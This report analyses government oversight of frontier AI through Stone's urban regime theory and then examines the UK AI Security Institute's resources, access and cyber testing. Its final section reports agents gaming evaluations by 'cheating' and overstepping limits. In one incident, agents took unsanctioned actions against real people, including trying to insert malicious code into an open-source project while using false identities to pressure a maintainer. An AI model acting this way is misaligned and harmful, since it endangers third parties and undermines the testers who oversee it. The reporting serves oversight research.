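# Public–private coalitions and the resources of government oversight of frontier AI

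## What overseeing frontier AI requires, and who holds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and people in the field call these companies labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

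Governments oversee frontier AI models by testing them, restricting their release, investigating incidents, and enforcing rules against the companies that built them. Each of these four tasks requires some of six resources: legal authority, money, expertise, compute (the processing power used to train, run and test models), access to models and records, and a deployment channel (a route by which a model reaches its users).

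Four kinds of organisation take part in overseeing frontier AI. The labs build the models and run their own tests on them. Government testing bodies evaluate the models from outside the labs. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has a Commerce Department centre, called CAISI until 2026 and CAISSI since. Regulators hold legal powers over the companies. For example, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Independent auditors are private bodies outside the labs that check a lab's models or safety practices. METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models, already do some of this work.

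Public testing bodies and regulators both examine AI models, but only regulators can compel a lab to act. A testing body can report that a model is dangerous, but unless another authority steps in, the lab remains free to release it the next day. A regulator can order the lab to wait, demand documents or impose a fine. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for NIST, the US standards institute, whose work is measurement and evaluation science. But a regulator can have ample legal powers and lack the qualified staff to use them, as Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?*.

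### Testing a model

In pre-release testing, outsiders evaluate a model before the lab makes it generally available. What they can find depends first on the access the lab gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible types of access by depth.

Without early access, testers must wait for the commercial product, and by then any harm may have begun. The product's safeguards also hide part of what the model can do, and its usage limits may leave testers with too few samples for sound statistics.

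With black-box access, testers send prompts to the unreleased model and read its answers. The lab may go beyond ordinary user access by sharing the model's raw reasoning trace, switching off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Without these additions, testers cannot tell whether a model is declining to explain a cyberattack or is unable to. Even with them, testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and the result depends on how skilfully they prompt the model.

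Grey-box access lets testers see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, observe some of its internal signals, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data to bring out dormant abilities. White-box access lets them observe and intervene in all of the model's internal signals. Some attacks that work at this level uncover dangerous abilities that testers would miss by only questioning the model. The lab can give white-box access without handing over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Testers can work through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the lab's servers, or work on the lab's premises.

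Besides access to the model, testers may ask for information about what was in the training data, how the lab configured the product, what its internal tests found and which safety measures it applied. A lab can respond with little detail. OpenAI, for example, once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to considerably more, including governance records, the lab's allocation of compute and interviews with staff. They note that labs that currently share non-public material usually do so under custom contracts and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

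The lab also decides how much time outside testers get with a model. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run existing tests, but they can seldom build new ones or repeat those that failed.

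Labs have real reasons to limit outside access. An outsider who sees next-word probabilities can work out parts of a model's architecture, and deeper access makes it easier to reconstruct or steal the model. Charnock and colleagues think technical safeguards, confidentiality agreements and on-site work can contain most of this risk, but they concede that some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use at scale.

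Testing also requires compute, and agents have made it more expensive. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, calling other software and trying again when something fails. The tester pays for every step of every task, and again for each further configuration. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper agent testing, puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, at several hundred dollars, and that benchmark is one of the less expensive per task. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents tune the software that serves AI models. A full evaluation of one new agent takes 12 runs and costs roughly $70 to $1,650, depending mostly on the model.

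Sums like these are negligible for any government, but a danger test is meant to find the most a model can do, and that depends on how much the tester spends. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of agents that attack and defend computer systems, therefore tracks each model's success rate as the spending cap rises. (The study runs its tests with Inspect, software from UK AISI.) A tester who stops at a low cap learns only what the model can do within that budget, and a determined attacker may spend more.

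A serious inquiry can cost far more than a benchmark. Broadband Breakfast reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI and law programme at the University of Texas, told a panel in September 2026 that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had used $400,000 of credits in their inquiry into an OpenAI incident that July. OpenAI supplied the credits, which were worth more than 200 times the cost of the most expensive InferenceBench evaluation. As long as the weights stay with the lab, a public supercomputer cannot run the model, and a tester with money has to spend it on the lab's service or on a cloud company that the lab has licensed.

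### The shortage of expertise in government

Testing models requires people who can design the tests, notice when a model is underperforming, and tell a real danger from a flaw in the method. These people are also useful in the other three tasks, and governments find them hard to hire.

Pay is the obvious reason AI researchers choose industry. Labour makes up about 29 to 49% of total costs at labs that train frontier models, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), and training a single model can cost over $100 million. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70% of new AI-relevant PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023.

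In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Frazier says that less than 1% of AI PhDs go into government. The figure probably comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), which gives 0.67% for new AI doctorates in North America in 2021. Stanford HAI took its data from the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey of university computing departments. Of 281 graduates who went into industry, universities or government, 195 chose industry and 84 chose universities, which leaves two in government.

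Newer data show the same pattern, though less starkly. In a later Stanford HAI chart that runs to 2024, government's share is below 5% in every year since 2010, and industry's is 62.75% in 2024. The Computing Research Association's figures for 2025 show that 44 of the 1,515 US computing doctorates whose jobs were known, or 2.9%, went into government. The federal statistics for 2024, in NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, put the share at 2.4% of those with definite employment. Both series cover all of computing, so neither establishes the share for AI alone, and "a few per cent at most" is a safer claim than "under 1%". All these figures cover only first jobs, so they leave out people who join a public body later, such as an engineer who has spent ten years at a lab.

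Higher salaries alone would probably not close the gap. In CSET's *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, an older survey, 31% of AI PhDs said they would consider a government job, compared with 68% for a large company and 75% for a university. Between 64% and 70% rated each of growth opportunities, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research as extremely important, and they found government less attractive than academia on all four. A body that tests unreleased models can offer some of the technical challenge, but only while the labs keep sending it models.

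### Restricting a release

To hold a model back, a government needs legal authority or enough leverage to act without it. It also needs a reason it can defend, which requires testing and expertise. Under the Trump administration in 2026, according to Axios, the means have included threats of export controls, licensing requirements and negotiations with several agencies. Officials and companies had not agreed on how to measure whether a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, was severe enough to justify action. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a measure might have made export controls unnecessary.

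The decision then has to take effect through the deployment channel, which may be the lab's own app or programming interface, a cloud company's marketplace, or a limited-access programme for selected customers. Whoever runs the channel can check who customers are, admit or exclude them, keep certain functions switched off, and withdraw the model quickly. An official can order these steps, but the lab or the cloud company has to carry them out.

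Open-weight models are the exception because no one can cut off access to them once a lab has published the weights. Anyone can copy the weights and run the models on private machines. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School told the September panel that nobody knows how to deal with such models.

### Investigating an incident

To trace a harm back to its cause, an investigator needs records above all. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates why with an invented case. A financial firm uses another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the training data, planted a false document in the assistant's library or hidden instructions in a prompt. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also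 be the cause.

The financial firm has its own logs and can replay events in the parts of the system it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's developer can compare versions and trace the behaviour to training data. An outside regulator typically starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the others agree to share, so its conclusion carries the least confidence of the three. (Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the firm's position "grey-box", by which they mean logs without any of the model's interior; Charnock and colleagues use the word for partial access to the interior.)

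Delay makes an incident harder to investigate. The model's internal state during the incident is usually lost within moments, and once the developer updates the model, which it can do without notice, nobody outside the company can reproduce what happened. Legal authority to demand records therefore helps only if the developer kept them. Developers also have no standard procedure yet for disclosing such evidence.

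### Enforcing a rule

Enforcement is the oversight task that requires legal authority, which only governments hold. They can lose that authority quickly. President Trump scrapped a Biden-era executive order's requirement that companies share safety test results with the government.

Even a regulator that keeps its powers must prove a breach against a company that knows the system better. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how far the auditor has to take the company's word. An auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest of their four levels, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. A regulator that bases a penalty on today's evidence is therefore relying partly on the company's own account. The regulator also needs money for litigation, compute to repeat any disputed test, and, if the remedy is to withdraw the model, the cooperation of whoever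 runs the distribution channel.

The table sets the four tasks against the six resources and names the usual holder of each.

| Oversight task | Legal authority | Money | Expertise | Compute | Access to models and records | Deployment channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model | Government; dispensable while labs volunteer | Government; sometimes credits from the lab | Mostly labs; some in testing bodies and auditors | Labs and cloud companies | Lab | Not needed |
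| Restrict its release | Government | Government; modest sums | Mostly labs; some in testing bodies | Labs and cloud companies, for the tests behind the decision | Lab | Labs and cloud companies |
| Investigate an incident | Government | Government; sometimes credits from the lab | Mostly labs; a few auditors | Labs and cloud companies | Lab; a business customer holds its own logs | Labs and cloud companies, if harm is continuing |
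| Enforce a rule | Government | Government | Legal: government. Technical: mostly labs | Labs and cloud companies, for disputed tests | Lab | Labs and cloud companies, if the remedy is withdrawal |

Governments dominate the first two columns, and companies dominate the other four. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) traces this to the technology's origins. Private labs built frontier AI with private capital, and industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024. By contrast, public agencies and universities built the foundations of the internet, and the state kept control of them after private firms arrived.

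Ownership may not be decisive, however. Kim argues that when genetically modified crops appeared in the 1990s, governments regulated them without trying to match the biotechnology firms' research. They set rules for which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand. A government could likewise require AI labs to demonstrate safety beforehand, but it would still need people who can judge those demonstrations and some way to check the results itself. Most of those people and means of checking are inside the companies. Is a regulator that borrows these resources from the firms it oversees equipped for its task?

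## How coalition theory matches resources to tasks

The political scientist Clarence Stone studied a similar problem in city governments, which depend on private organisations for much of what they want to get done. His 1989 book *Regime Politics* was about Atlanta. In *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern*, Stone (1993) argued more generally that a coalition can govern only if it can gather resources that match what it is trying to do.

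### Why authority is not enough

Stone was arguing against pluralism, an older account of city politics whose classic works include Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. Pluralists assumed that elected officials who kept voters' support had enough authority to carry out their policies, so they focused on who won elections and who influenced the winners.

Stone thinks winning office lets a politician do relatively little. In a democracy with a market economy, private owners make most investment decisions, and organisations outside government hold much of the money, skill and manpower that a large change requires. A mayor can condemn a row of old buildings but cannot order a bank to finance what replaces them. The coalition that wins an election is therefore often different from the one that governs afterwards. Coercion also has limits, and according to Stone,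 a government can most easily force a change on private actors when a group outside government actively supports the measure and monitors whether those actors comply.

He distinguishes "power over" from "power to". Power over means getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and it is limited by the effort needed to overcome their resistance. Power to is the capacity to get something done, which partners create by combining their resources. Nobody can win that capacity in an election, because it doesn't exist until the partners start working together. Partners contribute unequally, and those who contribute more have more influence.

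The distinction also changes the effect of refusing to take part. Resistance makes control harder to maintain, whereas people who stay out of a cooperative coalition lose a share of whatever it produces. Stone uses this to explain why some coalitions last. Smith's encyclopedia entry, *Urban Regime Theory*, describes how Atlanta's white business elite and middle-class African Americans governed together from the decades after the Second World War, in a coalition that survived the city's shift to a black majority in the 1970s. Stone calls a stable arrangement of this kind a regime.

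What a regime does depends on who its members are, how they work together, and what resources they bring. Stone writes that a viable regime "must be able to mobilize resources commensurate with its main policy agenda". He reasons that people outside government join because they want particular things done. Members drift away if the coalition cannot deliver, which leaves room for a different one. If it delivers, they commit further, and others with compatible aims may join.

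### New Haven's redevelopment

Stone's worked example is New Haven, which Dahl had studied. Under Mayor Richard Lee, the city rebuilt much of its centre and displaced about a fifth of its population. Dahl credited Lee's skill at activating existing support and negotiating among many separate interests. Stone agrees that many residents wanted the city revived, but thinks this vague wish cannot explain how the rebuilding programme survived substantial opposition once demolition and delays began.

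Stone's explanation is that Lee had the right partners. He quotes Raymond Wolfinger, who also studied New Haven and attributed one major project's survival to technical skill, talent for public relations, Lee's control of his government and party, and his alliance with business and Yale University. The federal government offered money for urban renewal. Each partner also gained something. Lee got a visible achievement, the planners could build their reputations, the party got patronage to distribute, and Yale and the downtown businesses got better surroundings. New schools and housing for the elderly brought in further support and helped the coalition manage the conflict.

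The programme's opponents in New Haven apparently had nothing it needed. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, however, small property owners worried about taxes had enough votes to veto the city's redevelopment programme in a referendum, and they did so.

### Four agendas and what they require

Stone sorts city regimes into four types by how difficult their tasks are. He draws the first three from research on American cities, but the fourth is largely hypothetical.

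| Regime type | What it tries to do | Governing task | Resources it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Keep routine services going, often with low taxes | Routine delivery | Little beyond periodic approval from voters |
| Development | Change land use to promote growth or counter decline | Coordination among a few leading institutions | Legal power to acquire land, private investment, development expertise, contacts within business, public subsidy |
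| Middle-class progressive | Protect the environment and historic buildings, secure affordable housing, obtain social benefits from developers | Complex regulation | Everything development needs, plus organisations that can inform and mobilise citizens |
| Lower-class opportunity expansion | Widen access to education, good jobs and ownership of homes and businesses | Mass mobilisation | Everything a progressive regime needs, plus mass involvement and probably money from outside the city |

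A maintenance regime is the easiest to run, but it offers its members little. Officials give up the chance to achieve something notable, and businesses have to accept current conditions, even if the city is declining.

Development is harder, though still fairly manageable. Only a few institutions must cooperate, and each expects to profit, so the mayor seldom needs to force anyone. The public only has to not vote the coalition out. Redevelopment also consists of separate projects, so if one fails, the others can go ahead. The coalition can share out the contracts, fees and jobs from these projects to win over doubters.

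A progressive regime asks the same investors to accept limits. It may require a developer to include affordable flats or pay into a social fund, but it gets these benefits only if somebody still wants to build. Officials therefore have to monitor companies and keep adjusting the mix of rewards and penalties. Stone calls this "a complex form of regulation". It is partly voluntary and partly coercive, and businesses can always invest elsewhere. In *Who is Governed*, Stone (2009) gives the example of American unions, which weakened over time as companies moved their operations away from the older cities where unions had been most successful.

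The threat to leave is not always decisive. Stone points out that even declining cities usually have districts that investors want, so they have something to bargain over. A city can also look for other partners. New York's long-running progressive housing policy, for example, drew partly on money from labour unions. A regime that coerces needs citizens who keep paying attention, as in San Francisco, where referendums were central to regulating development.

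The fourth type adds a problem of trust, because each side has to act before it has good evidence that the other will. A school compact might guarantee jobs to graduates, but pupils who have learned to expect little will not work towards those jobs unless they believe the guarantee. If few pupils take up the offer, the employers withdraw.

Overseeing frontier AI resembles the progressive agenda because most governments want labs to keep building models but also to accept limits on them, and a lab can respond by withholding a model or moving its work. A coalition formed to build AI, such as the US government's Genesis Mission, is closer to the development agenda because its members all want the project to go ahead. Voluntary testing lies between the two. It involves a handful of organisations that can all gain, and the government doesn't have to force anyone until a test result gives it a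 reason to delay the product.

### How coalitions drift towards what is easy

Stone thinks people's preferences depend partly on what looks achievable, whereas the pluralist account treats politics as adding up the settled preferences people bring to it. In Stone's view, people want to make a difference and seldom join a lost cause. When they do join a cause, they make it more achievable, which draws in others.

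The coalition members with the most resources have an influence that requires neither threats nor persuasion. What they are willing to support becomes feasible, and other members come to prefer it. Money is especially useful because a coalition can spend it on almost anything, and because people who barely trust each other can still do business. Stone suggests that governments may pursue much of what they do because the means are readily available, rather than because powerful people want it. New Haven's city hall came to want redevelopment partly because federal money and business partners made it possible. No comparable inducement existed for a coalition built around education, for example. Baltimore spent years turning its harbour over to conventions and tourism while it neglected its schools.

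The same drift could affect an AI regulator. If labs readily gave it models to test but seldom gave it records of what went wrong after release, it would do many tests and few investigations. It would hire people who are good at testing and report on what it had tested, and it might come to regard testing as its proper job even if nobody had argued against investigations.

Stone thinks the drift is avoidable. He gives political leaders the job of bringing in partners whose interests go beyond profit and combining small, achievable steps into something larger.

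### Capture as a different failure

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and against the public's. It can produce the same weak oversight as a lack of resources, but the cause is different. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts something as capture only if the policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Lobbying that leads to a good rule is therefore not capture, nor is a bad rule that industry did nothing to obtain, even if industry benefits from it. On this definition, a regulator that drops an investigation because it has too few engineers has not been captured.

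Wei and his co-authors interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Two sessions were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five were with academics and other researchers, and ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, and four were in Europe. Nobody came from a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer asked about the goals of regulation and the companies trying to shape it, then showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

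Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. The experts described companies steering discussion towards some risks and away from others, promoting their own safety policies as the standard, and warning that regulation would let China take the lead. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although public debate about AI and capture often centres on large firms using regulation to keep out rivals.

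Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. They gave this view in early 2024, when, as Wei and colleagues note, neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so they could say little about how a regulator behaves once it has a company to punish. They were also a small group, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and they chose from a prepared list. The counts reflect what these experts worried about and don't measure how much any one kind of influence changed policy.

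Borrowed resources can still lead to regulatory capture. A company that supplies expertise also chooses which facts to share. One interviewee recalled a congressional hearing at which former officials, then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful knowledge with points that suited their employer. Others said that some government posts depend on outside funding, which companies sometimes provide. Wei and colleagues still regard industry participation as inevitable and often desirable, because regulators need industry's knowledge. Their remedies include more technical capacity in government and civil society, funding independent of industry, and requirements that companies give access. These would also leave regulators with fewer resource gaps for companies to fill.

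Even a well-resourced regulator, with excellent staff and full access, can go easy on a company, for instance because its officials hope to work there.

### Two tests for a regulator

Stone's condition concerns the coalition as a whole. In a coalition that regulates, the lab under oversight may have a strong interest in the task failing. The condition is therefore worth applying twice, once with that lab's contribution and once without it. This two-part test is this report's extension of Stone's condition.

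For each resource an oversight task needs, N is the amount required, G is the amount the regulator holds, P is the amount that partners other than the overseen lab contribute, and L is the amount the lab contributes.

- The regulator is **adequate with cooperation** if G + P + L is at least N for every resource.
- It is **adequate in conflict** if G + P is at least N for every resource.

Both tests apply to each resource separately because a surplus of one does not automatically cover a shortage of another. Spare money, for example, helps with missing records only if someone will sell them. Legal authority and access cannot be counted in units, so for these the question is whether anyone in the coalition can provide what the task requires.

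Two complications affect the second test. First, a regulator may have the power to compel a lab to hand something over, which then belongs under G only if the regulator would notice a refusal and could penalize it. Second, some partners depend on the lab. A cloud company may run the model under a licence from the lab, and an auditor may have a contract that the lab can end. Their contributions belong under L if they would disappear along with the lab's.

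In a hypothetical country, a lab announces a model that may help attackers break into power stations. The country's Model Safety Office has 30 days to test the model and, if it proves dangerous, keep it off the market. All the figures below are invented.

| Resource | Needed | Office | Other partners | Lab | Enough with the lab? | Enough without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Power to delay a release | Yes | None | None | Yes | Yes |
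| Money | $5 million | $6 million | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Expertise | 20 specialists | 8 | 6, from an independent auditor | 10 | Yes (24) | No (14) |
| Compute | 60,000 processor-hours | 20,000 | 50,000, from a cloud company | None | Yes (70,000) | Yes (70,000) |
| Access to models and records | A version without safeguards, and the lab's own test results | None | None | Both | Yes | No |
| Deployment channel | Control of the cloud marketplace and the lab's app | None | Marketplace | App | Yes | No |

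The Office has adequate resources if the lab cooperates. If the lab stops cooperating, the Office is six specialists short, has no model to test, and cannot close the lab's app. It still has enough compute, but nothing to run on it. It can order a delay, but it would have no test results to defend the order and would depend on the lab to obey.

Suppose the legislature responds by paying for six more specialists and letting the Office demand the model and the test results, with heavy fines for a lab that refuses or leaves its app running. The Office would then formally pass the second test. But if its specialists could not tell whether the lab had handed over a weakened model or incomplete results, the lab could withhold what the Office needs without being fined, and the Office would still fail on access.

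A lab may stay in the coalition even if the regulator fails the second test. Stone's account of "power to" gives a reason to expect this, since a lab that leaves loses whatever membership brings, perhaps government contracts or credibility with customers. But the lab will weigh that loss against what the regulator asks for. It can easily accept a safety test that takes a few days, but it may leave rather than withdraw its main product. A regulator that passes only the first test can do its job as long as its demands don't make the lab prefer to leave, and its officials will probably learn which demands would do that. The same limit applies to older regulators that have delegated certification to the manufacturers they oversee.

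### Does a theory of cities apply?

Researchers have criticised regime theory for explaining too little and for covering too much. Mossberger and Stoker, in *The evolution of urban regime theory*, argue that some scholars stretched the concept until it risked becoming meaningless. According to Smith, Stone meant a stable group with a shared agenda that develops over a long period, but others used "regime" for almost any set of public and private actors working together, including short-term arrangements for a single project.

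This is a serious warning for AI, where many arrangements between governments and labs are only a few years old. Calling one of them a regime would imply a stability that nobody has yet observed. The two tests don't assume stability, because they check only whether a set of partners has what a task requires at a given time, and the result can change from year to year.

In a related criticism, Jonathan Davies, whose work Smith summarises, argued in 2003 that the local partnerships then common in Britain were not regimes, because they lacked the mutual dependence between city hall and business that had produced American regimes. In Britain's more centralised system, government kept the authority and made the decisions, and business involvement was mainly symbolic. The objection is sound for a partnership that could do its work without the company, but it has less force in frontier AI, because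 a government cannot test an unreleased model until the lab provides it. Whether the lab needs the government as much probably varies from country to country.

In a 2001 article, Dowding criticizes the typology of regimes. He admires Stone's book on Atlanta because it explains why politicians backed by different voters built similar governing coalitions. He argues that as scholars added more types of regime, the analysis became more descriptive and explained less. He would rather take the types apart and look for the underlying factors, which he finds in theories of collective action, the study of how people cooperate for a common end.

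Dowding's criticism is a good reason to take the resource condition from Stone and leave the four types as an analogy. But the condition explains nothing if it is applied only after the result is known, because one can always say that a successful regulator's resources matched its task and a failed regulator's did not. It is informative only if someone works out what the task requires before looking at the result, as in the invented example with its 20 specialists. Even then, it identifies what is missing but doesn't explain why a partner joined or what would make it leave.

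The difference between a city and a country may be the largest obstacle. *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern* concedes that national authority generally reaches further than local authority, and appears to reach significantly further in Europe than in the United States. Hochschild (2008), in *Clarence N. Stone and the Study of Urban Politics*, adds that cities are near the bottom of a federal system, have no courts comparable to the federal ones, and arguably rely more on face-to-face relationships than nations do. A national legislature can create new powers, raise far more money than a city, and bar a product from the whole country.

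These powers matter most for legal authority and money, the two resources that governments already hold in frontier AI, and less for the other four. For example, a legislature can quickly approve a salary budget, but assembling a team of experienced model testers takes more than funding. Stone similarly argues that in countries with strong states, many essential activities remain in private hands, and a government that wants to rearrange them needs private cooperation. The national case is also more like a city than it first appears, because only a few labs are at the frontier. Officials and lab executives can therefore deal with each other directly, much as a mayor deals with the leading local employers.

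*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes a similar mutual dependence between AI companies and states, and rejects the idea that the two simply compete for control. It uses cases from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia to examine how each side strengthens or weakens the other. States can offer or withhold subsidies and priority access to chips and energy. Companies can improve public services and military technology, but they can also relocate to avoid regulation or keep the details of their models secret. Their bargaining position resembles that of Stone's investors, except that an AI company may threaten to leave a whole country. The paper's framework records whether an action increases or reduces one side's power, but not whether the resources on either side are sufficient for a particular task, which Stone's condition adds.

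The theory may also be specific to one period. The article *Can Urban Regimes Travel in Time and Space?* argues that it reflects how governments and companies behaved in industrial-era America, and that it takes too little account of globalisation and new kinds of political actors. Stone (2009), in *Through A Glass Darkly*, had also suggested that it might be time to refocus the theory. Stone (2015), in *Reflections on Regime Politics From Governing Coalition to Urban Political Order*, proposed replacing the urban regime with a broader idea, a political order with several tiers. Stone (2015), in *Now and Then*, an essay on Atlanta, dated the close-knit coalitions to the redevelopment era, roughly 1945 to 1980. Since then, he wrote, leadership has fragmented. Organised business plays a smaller part, while universities, hospitals and foundations play a larger one, often through separate projects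 that do not form a coherent whole.

If Stone is right about cities, we should not expect an AI oversight coalition to last for decades as Atlanta's did. But his later work still pays close attention to resources. In the 2015 essay, he reports that neighbourhood groups do best when they have an institution at the centre, such as a city department, belong to a staffed alliance that works on several issues, or have their own research capacity. In Denver, a foundation supplied the research, so the groups did not have to rely on the developers for it.

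## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise and money without legal powers

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023, before it had passed any law on frontier AI, to test models, advise ministers and fund safety research. The institute has the expertise to study a model closely, but it cannot order a lab to hand one over, change it or keep it off the market.

### Money, staff and compute

The institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. The column also puts the institute's government funding in 2025 at £240 million, which presumably covers several years. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's budget is about eight times that of the US testing centre. The institute may receive more money from the latest Budget, which put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered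 cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The announcement gives no separate figure for the institute.

The AI Security Institute had a little over 30 researchers in May 2024. It later reported on its home page that it had more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and described itself as operating like a startup inside government. Few new AI PhDs choose government, a shortage the institute has partly avoided by hiring experienced people, but it still has to compete with the labs for them.

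Some of the money for the institute's research programme comes from companies it tests. Its Alignment Project funds outside researchers working to make AI systems behave as intended, and supports 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of a total of over £27 million, and Microsoft also gave money, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). These contributions don't pay for the institute's model tests, so a lab could not stop a test by withdrawing its money. But roughly a fifth of the scheme's funding depends on one lab's goodwill, the kind of dependence Wei and colleagues wanted governments to avoid.

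The institute has its own computing platform, where it sets tasks for AI agents and isolates them from its other systems. Public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol can provide more computing power, but only for open-weight models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI, including £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. Even if all of that money were spent on processors for the institute, the institute would still need the labs' permission to test their closed models.

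### The terms of access

Labs give the institute access to their models under voluntary agreements. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on this basis for several years, signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The same minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. For some tests, the institute can also switch off a lab's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block requests for help with hacking.

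The public knows much less about which labs take part. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access to their newest models as Google DeepMind gave to Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Confidentiality may make labs more willing to share, but it also lets a lab stay out without Parliament or the lab's customers noticing.

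### Simulated attacks on a company network

Much of the institute's published work in 2026 concerned cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as finding flaws in software. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. The same labs' GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 passed around 50%.

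Short tasks cannot show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent must work through by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs in April. GPT-5.5 was the second, in 2 of 10 runs according to Digital Watch and 3 of 10 according to a later count. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

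Ten runs are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but not enough to rank the models. The standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% with 6. Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the institute defines cheating as pursuing something outside the original task or breaking a rule the testers had given the model.

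The institute supplied the tasks, the simulated network and the people who analysed the results. Only Anthropic could supply Mythos Preview, which it had offered to selected technology companies rather than the public, as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* notes.

### The July incident

In late July the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs and gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

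According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

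Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is probably less reliable than these percentages suggest, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs the task prompt was also wrong, which gave the agent reason to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute could not establish how far the agents distinguished the real internet from a fictional test.

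The incident exposed weaknesses in the institute's safeguards as well as in the models. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It admits that it had allowed earlier, weaker models open internet access and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

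The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing real-time monitoring. It also planned an outside review by METR. Safe testing had come to require more expertise and equipment as models became more capable, and the institute fell behind for a time despite its large budget.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

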